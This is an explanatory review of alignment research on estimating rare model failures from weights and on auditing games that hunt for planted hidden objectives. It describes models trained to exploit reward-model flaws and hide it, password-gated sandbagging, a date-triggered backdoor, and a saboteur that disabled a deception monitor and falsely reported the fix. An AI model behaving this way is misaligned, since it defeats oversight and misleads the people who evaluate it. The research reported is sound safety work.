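The Alignment Research Center argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. A proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must use that term's worst-case value.

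The centre gives the example of an image network in which one unit detects curves and passes its result to a later unit. To prove anything about the later unit, a researcher must show that no other unit cancels the signal. In practice, people assume no such unit exists until someone finds one. The centre wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic, with estimates that assume no structure by default and change when someone points out structure.

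The transformers that find the largest number support part of the argument. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of attention that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy hardly changed (99.93 per cent instead of 99.92), yet a proof about the original network still has to bound that part's effect. The Alignment Research Center's *max of k writeup* (2024) analyses the same kind of transformer by estimating such effects instead of bounding them, and gets much closer to the true accuracy than the short proofs do. But the estimate doesn't guarantee anything. If someone hid a trigger in weights that look like noise, an estimate that assumes they are noise would miss it, while a valid proof would have to allow for it.

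The centre also argues that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. For example, nearly everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because there seems to be no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. In 2024, the centre listed this among statements considered out of reach of proof.

The comparison with π is weaker than it looks, because the statement about π covers infinitely many digits. A network has finitely many weights, and a computer can often measure the noise by carrying out the multiplications. Noise makes a proof longer but not impossible. Gross told Filan that multiplying out the matrices would be feasible even in a large model. The non-linear steps between them are the problem, because tracking every way they might interact can take as much computation as running the model on every input.

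The argument is therefore strongest for claims about a deep network's performance over all its inputs, and less convincing for narrower properties. Reluplex proved φ₃ for the ACAS Xu networks without anyone understanding how they worked, because the errors stayed small enough over the range of encounters that φ₃ covers.

Developers might also be able to change a network so that proofs about it are easier. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress noise. This retraining can't remove activity that is irrelevant to one task but needed for another. He thought dealing with that activity would require arranging the network's internal representations more systematically. In 2025 he said he had not met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, although the largest successes so far were on toy tasks.

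### From small networks to large ones

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers that find the largest number have about 19 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, yet Gross and colleagues proved a fairly tight bound for them. These transformers have one attention step and no ReLUs, while the 432-parameter network applies ReLUs ten times in a row. That is a bad sign for language models, which have many layers and run again for every token they write.

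Small networks might also be unusually hard to explain because they have so few units. The trained network has 16 units for a task that the hand-built version does with 22, so it may have to use the same units for several purposes. A larger network could have room to use separate units for each purpose, but this is only a possibility so far.

The centre points out that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This seems right, but a developer who wants to rule out one behaviour may not need a full understanding. The failure on the 432-parameter network is stronger evidence against being able to explain everything a model does than against being able to prove something useful about it.

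AI systems that write proofs could reduce the human labour. Gross and colleagues designed their strategies by hand, and much of the later work was tedious calculation with error terms. An automated prover would also have a clear target, because a computer can check a proof and measure its length and the tightness of its bound. Gross sees this as an advantage over asking a model to describe a network in words, where a plausible description may be wrong.

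But the proof lengths in his work measure the effort of checking a proof, while a better prover makes proofs easier to find. If the noise in a network really has no structure, even the best prover may have no short proof to find. AI would help most if the noise only looks structureless to people, as might be true of the 11 unexplained units.

Christiano is trying something similar, but with estimates in place of proofs. Gradient descent finds a network's behaviour, and he hopes a similar search could find an explanation without using much more compute than training. He thinks the chance that explaining is that easy is less than 50-50. If the centre's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that the centre will find out within 6 to 12 months.

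## Estimating rare behaviour from the weights without a proof

The Alignment Research Center wants to use a network's parameters to estimate how often the network will misbehave, without requiring a proof. The estimate has to be at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. The centre hopes the estimate will be far more accurate for failures too rare to turn up in a test.

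In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's work, Jacob Hilton describes a model that checks with every input whether it is 2032 yet. As long as the answer is no, it behaves as its developers want. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect that other details, such as the president's name, don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, so that a tiny share of the articles are convincing by chance. That share may be too small to find by sampling, but a method that analyses the weights might still detect that the bad behaviour is possible. The tiny probability matters because it could become large when the inputs change, in this case on 1 January 2032.

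Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of rare behaviour. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure shows they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

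This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs show the risk of assuming independence without evidence from the network's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The centre conjectures that an estimator working from the weights can always be as accurate with a similar amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

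In its main version, the network M has parameters θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a remaining part x. The principle states that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of 1/ε² samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
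3. G is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, which it could do if the estimator had to answer only one question. With many possible contexts, the explanation can't list all the answers and has to describe something about how the network works.

The centre expects that the explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm would read it instead. This is a major difference from the hand-made explanations of small networks.

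An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the centre also proposes a "train and explain" version. Every training procedure should have a matching procedure that produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would double, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

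The conjecture is strong enough to imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the networks' strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

### Never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, Michael Winer gives a working rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have seen. Under this rule, a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average error. Similarly, a correlation between two units inside the network on 100 samples is no reason to expect that correlation on other inputs.

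In Winer's example, the task is to estimate the average of a function λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion). To find λ(i), count the prime factors of i, including repeats. An even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers and find 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number. Their values sum to 40. A sampler divides this sum by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar.

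A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that even and odd are equally common, and that the value for one number can't be used to predict the value for another. Its first estimate is therefore 0. Each number it checks changes the estimate only by that number's share of the total, so after 1,000 checks the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, in size. The mechanistic estimate is then about 1,000 times closer to the truth than the sampler's. But if either assumption is wrong, the estimate may be terrible, and checking 1,000 numbers will hardly correct it. The centre claims only that when such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason, which could be given to the estimator in an explanation.

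The assumptions look sound in this example because, as Winer notes, the first is a theorem and the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. There is much less reason to be confident in them for a trained network. The rule is still attractive for safety, because any method that generalises from tests would give the wrong answer about a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

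### Wide networks with random weights

The centre's best result so far is for untrained networks, whose weights are still the random numbers set before training begins.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks with n units in every layer. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and each input from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate one such network's average output over all inputs from its weights.

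Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input. We can illustrate this with the toy network from the ACAS Xu section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Let x₁ and x₂ now be independent standard normal variables.

- Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.
- x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
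- The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ² has mean σ/√(2π), which is 0.564 here.
- Adding the two gives an average output of 1.128.

This answer is exact apart from rounding. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.01.

With more layers, the method has to approximate. The outputs of a ReLU aren't normally distributed, because half of them may be zero and the rest are positive. The method describes such distributions with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from normal, and are all zero if it is exactly normal.

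The user chooses the highest order of cumulant, K, to track. The method calculates exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants, and it approximates the effect of the ReLUs with the first terms of a series. The approximation is better in wider layers, because each unit adds up many inputs and such sums tend to be close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K once the network is wide enough.

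To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each taking about n² multiplications per layer, so its running time is proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation is n times faster, with a running time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, an ε² no larger than about 1/n², and polynomial functions in place of ReLUs. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the method is faster.

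In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers. With four, the advantage was mostly between 10 and 100 times, and slightly more in some cases. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

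### Events too rare to sample

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They changed the network's last step to output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the value exceeds 3.

Estimating an event's probability p from N samples gives a typical relative error of 1/√(Np). When p is below 1/N, this error exceeds 100 per cent, and guessing zero would be more accurate. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than every other method tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N.

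Results on language models have been less encouraging. Hilton describes experiments on models with one to four layers and about a million parameters, where the "catastrophe" was a particular rare word becoming the model's top choice. This had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times.

The best white-box method split the model's last-layer activations on each sample into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, giving n² combinations from n samples. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling of inputs did better still. Hilton concedes that the line between the two approaches is blurry, since the importance sampling used gradients from inside the model, while the white-box method used only the last layer.

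### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation, even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n. This conjectured bound is small only when the network is much wider than it is deep.

In June 2026, the centre and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on the method by writing algorithms that estimate the average outputs of random networks (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants could use any approach, including sampling, within the same limit on arithmetic operations.

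Sampling did best in the first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The leading methods tended to be variations of it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes a mechanistic entry that greatly improved on ordinary cumulant propagation but still had about eight times the squared error of a carefully chosen set of sample inputs.

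For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which would lower the conjectured error limit for third-order methods by a factor of 512. Cumulant methods do seem to have become more competitive. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a cumulant method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on a measure that combines error and computation. 504aldo was then in around tenth place and had used Claude to write all the code.

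Submissions closed on 17 October, but these standings are provisional because the final ranking depends on running each team's chosen entry on new networks. The results so far suggest that reading the weights beats sampling when a random network is wide enough for its depth, but may not when the network is deeper relative to its width.

### A counterexample to a stronger conjecture

The centre had also made a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling. A sampler's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its "cumulative squared error", the sum of these errors over all N, grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The centre conjectured that some mechanistic estimator would always keep this sum finite.

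In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) published a counterexample on 4 December showing that it isn't always possible to find estimators with the desired property. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and the researchers verified it in the proof checker Lean. They had already found such estimators for several problems, including estimating what share of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logic formula.

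The conjecture mattered because it might have provided a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". AI systems could then have searched for estimators that beat sampling without anyone having to judge how they worked. The substitute would still have been imperfect, because some non-mechanistic methods also beat ordinary sampling by spreading their sample inputs more evenly.

Hilton and colleagues say the result only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample doesn't refute. But the principle is hard to refute as long as its third condition is undefined. Researchers have to decide case by case whether an estimator counts as mechanistic, and if they can't find a good explanation for some network, they can always suppose that one exists.

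They also say that spending about a person-year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The centre has since put more effort into conceptual work.

### From random networks to deployed models

The centre compares its result on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation ignores most high-order departures from a normal distribution, but training can make some of them important. The centre wants to give the estimator "advice" about which ones to track and to update it after each training step.

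The centre doesn't yet know what the advice should look like. Winer writes that it hasn't found even one non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo shows that this work is still at an early stage.

Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot, whereas Wu and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their inputs. Winer points out that the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help is to measure it. He thinks sampling is acceptable here because training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. A developer could therefore learn the distribution from examples and then deduce how the model responds to it. This argument is weaker when some users are attackers, who choose inputs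 to defeat the developer.

The estimator also needs a mathematical definition of the catastrophe whose probability it estimates. The centre has suggested a detector made of several AI models that investigate each output, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the centre's research is the question of what to align a model to. This is much the same problem as writing the "judge" that Melo and colleagues needed.

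Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient inspector could learn more from the scrambled version than from its inputs and outputs. The centre replies that the inspector must watch the training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. A developer could do that, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished model could not.

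### Christiano's odds and the sceptics

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. Achieving them would mean finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, on real-world data, before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

He thinks the research is worthwhile as a backup. He sees a 20–30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. He guesses that the centre's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of a takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

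One commenter thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods, and that no alignment technique now in use has a realistic chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano replied that developers could push current methods much harder than they do. If the commenter is right, the need for an alternative is greater, but the centre's approach is no more likely to work.

Another commenter objected that alignment isn't a property of the weights alone, because whether an answer is helpful or manipulative can depend on who asked, what they wanted and what happens next. Even a complete explanation of the computation, they said, wouldn't show which differences matter. Christiano agrees that an estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. But he told a third commenter that one could estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find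 something horribly wrong, and that this estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He acknowledges that this would fail if investigators couldn't detect the takeover.

Nobody can also check the estimates for the rarest behaviours, where they would be most useful. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with about 17 billion samples, but in practice nobody could draw enough samples to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from one a thousand times higher. Developers could test the method on more common failures and then trust it for rare ones, but they would be assuming that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones.

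## Searching a language model for an objective hidden in it

A search for a hidden aim is easier to check than an estimate for the rarest behaviours, because researchers can plant the aim themselves. In an "auditing game", one team trains a model to have an unwanted aim or habit, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the aim or habit is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, run at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it.

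### A model that exploits its grader

Developers of chatbots often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of people. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws for imaginary reward models, which gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and answers that ended with film recommendations.

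Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the model in the same three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents that describe the flaws, including reports of a fictional Oxford study.
2. They rewarded answers that exploited the flaws, but left out five flaws as a test.
3. They questioned the model about its behaviour and trained it not to admit what it was doing.

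After the second stage, the copy also exploited the five flaws it knew only from the documents. This is the main evidence that the model has an aim and not just a collection of odd habits. Concealment fits the same aim, because one of the invented flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such flaws.

Three of the four teams in the original game had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified its hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, inspecting the model's internal activity and using unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not identify the objective.

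One such prompt makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to conceal something as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the same thing in another role. In the original game, 1.2 per cent of these messages revealed something about the flaws, so about 250 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such message. Asking for a third-person description of the assistant revealed something in 11.4 per cent of samples. Neither method worked on the public copy after its concealment training.

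The three successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training data contained documents that explained the flaws in plain English. A team that noticed the chocolate could search for an explanation and find one. One of the inspection tools had also been trained on those documents. All four teams studied the same model, so the game tested only one planted aim.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

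As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and auditors have several ways to interpret them.

The simplest method is a probe. Researchers record the model's internal activity h while it gives, for example, honest and deceptive answers, then choose w and b so that the score w·h + b is high for the deceptive ones. Calculating the score takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a developer can use the probe on every conversation. But a high score means only that the activity resembles the deceptive examples in one respect. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for.

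A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of things to look for. It approximates the activity as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the f values, so most of them are zero for any given token. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

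The names given to features can be misleading. In the public copy of the hidden-aim model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or used needless decimals. It was also active on the documents about the flaws, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to one idea. But before any of this training, the feature was mostly active on scientific and technical text, such as chemistry terms. An auditor who didn't know the hidden aim might have ignored the feature, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped.

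Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features affect one another. They replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute, like those that Ladner and Althoff studied, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram of the computation for one prompt.

These tools leave a lot unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that their sparse autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that their best stand-in for the original model chose the same next token only about half the time. There is no comparable figure for probes, because a probe detects one property and doesn't reconstruct the rest of the computation.

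Even a much smaller unexplained share could contain a dangerous mechanism. Variance measures how much the activity changes across typical text, so a mechanism active on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to it. A sparse autoencoder could therefore explain 99.9 per cent of the variance and still miss the mechanism an auditor most needs to find.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the original game with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and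 combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent.

They had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One commenter objected that the agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberately doing research badly.

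In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used two kinds of training data (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and two strengths of concealment training, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

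An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second AI that writes openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second AI that sets up prompts for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
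| Chat, and a second AI that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and "steering" the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't look inside the model. They helped the agent only when a second AI wrote the prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it succeeded no more often than with chat, partly because it often didn't use the methods. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have had the model continue raw text, it never tried.

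Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering models towards honesty often caused them to produce false confessions of misalignment, which the agent wasted time investigating.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but made a large difference in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder gave a good clue by showing features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

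The training method mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. On this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost four points on the hardest. An auditor who tested the tools only on the easiest group would therefore be far too confident in them.

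The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by current standards. A stronger agent would probably choose better prompts and infer more from a clue, but auditing stronger models would also require a stronger agent.

### Games with innocent models

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour. In practice an auditor must also recognise a model that has none, which proved difficult in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the game's five models, two of which were "sandbagging", meaning they concealed abilities during tests. Sandbagging matters because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

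Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which performed at full strength only if the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that the hidden abilities were there. The other three models did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three of the other models as sandbaggers.

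Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging, partly because of the double negatives. The auditors found it hard to decide when to trust the probes.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. In the end, the auditors classified two out of five models correctly.

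This result is poor for detection but fairly good for developers, who can give every model this brief training before measuring its abilities, even if they don't suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to might be harder to fix than one with a password.

Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic; two other models were not saboteurs. When one of the saboteurs had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, it disabled the parts that looked for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed.

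An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but its average scores and final summary didn't reveal them, because even the innocent models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He missed a simpler clue. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed" to complete, one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

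Treutlein and colleagues say that their result covers only overt sabotage. A saboteur that recognised an audit could behave well until it ended, and automated audits are often easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a "realism win rate" to measure how well audit conversations pass for real ones. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

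### From planted aims to natural ones

Developers mainly want to know whether auditors would find an aim that arose by accident in training. Success with planted aims is evidence of this ability only if accidental aims are about as easy to find, and there are reasons to think they could be easier or harder.

Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that develop on their own. Researchers usually add them with a short period of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the model's internal activity in a readable way. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely, and no documents in the training data would describe it. Auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find, while auditors of a real model may stop once they have an innocent explanation.

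Planted aims may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The organisers of the sandbagging game designed their models to defeat the auditors, which would not happen if the aim arose by accident in training. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so their chain of thought contained no plan to find. A model that had to work out when to sandbag might reveal its plan there, or it might adapt to the audit and be even harder to catch.

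Auditors have found problematic behaviour that nobody planted, such as a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic's agents found in Claude 4. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, a common and unintended result of training. According to the research institute Ai2, Goodfire has also traced unwanted behaviour in an open model back to individual training examples.

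These successes make it less likely that the tools work only on artificial cases. But researchers already knew about reward hacking and could collect examples of it, which they can't do for an aim nobody has discovered. They also can't calculate a success rate for natural cases. Anthropic's agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but nobody knows how many unplanted ones Claude 4 had.

The missing success rate determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit never reports an aim that isn't there. If the audit would find a real aim 87 per cent of the time, the rate for the best tool on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.4 per cent:

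0.10 × 0.13 / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.90) ≈ 0.014

If the audit would find a hidden objective only 22 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest models, then finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has one only to 8 per cent. For an objective that arose naturally, the developer doesn't know which figure is closer, or whether the true one lies outside this range. Repeating the audit may not help much, because each run can miss the same thing for the same reason.

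A positive finding doesn't depend on this rate in the same way. Once an auditor has a hypothesis, they can test whether the model behaves as predicted on new prompts. An auditor who finds a model disabling a safety monitor has good evidence of a problem, however unreliable the search was.

### The dispute over interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent optimist about interpretability, set the goal that it should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He pointed out that developers can currently find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

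The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when the model deceives its developers. Such a model could give exactly the answers they want, but the computation that produces those answers would presumably be harder to fake.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once found this argument convincing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that it relies on a lower standard for interpretability than for testing. Researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but to show there is none they would have to know they hadn't missed it. He asks whether that would require understanding 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent. He expects neither interpretability nor testing to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers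 might produce one.

A commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could get round the problem by running only that part, which would leave out any deceptive mechanism. Someone warned in reply that the supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of its features. A more immediate difficulty is that nobody is close to understanding 99.9 per cent of a model. One participant estimated that existing explanations covered at most 20–50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

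Another commenter argued in favour of interpretability that companies put far more effort into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into disguising a test model. Black-box methods may therefore look better in the auditing games than they would in real audits, since a real model's answers have had more training to look harmless while its internal activity may not have. If so, AuditBench understates the value of white-box tools. This is plausible, but the stronger concealment training in AuditBench also made the white-box tools less effective.

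In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he no longer expected interpretability or anything else to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He wants developers to combine many imperfect methods that fail in different ways, so that deception becomes riskier for the model. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

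In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had therefore stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would instead choose tasks on which it could measure progress with current models. He was influenced by an Anthropic study in which simply adding a direction to a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

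Amodei's and Nanda's views are partly compatible, because detecting most problems would be very useful even if the remaining ones couldn't be ruled out. AuditBench's best tool already finds 58 per cent of planted behaviours, but no developer could treat that rate as assurance that a particular model has no hidden aim. Amodei and Nanda disagree over whether better tools would eventually make a search that finds nothing convincing, and the auditing games can't settle this until researchers know how planted aims compare with those that arise naturally.

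### Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI

Developers are already using these tools on their most advanced models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would work inside the company. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment.

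Someone who follows a training run has an advantage over the teams in most auditing games, who received a finished model. They can compare the model before and after a behaviour appears, and may be able to find the data that caused it.

But the arrangement is designed more to help OpenAI improve its models than to assure the public that they are safe. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks much like contract work.

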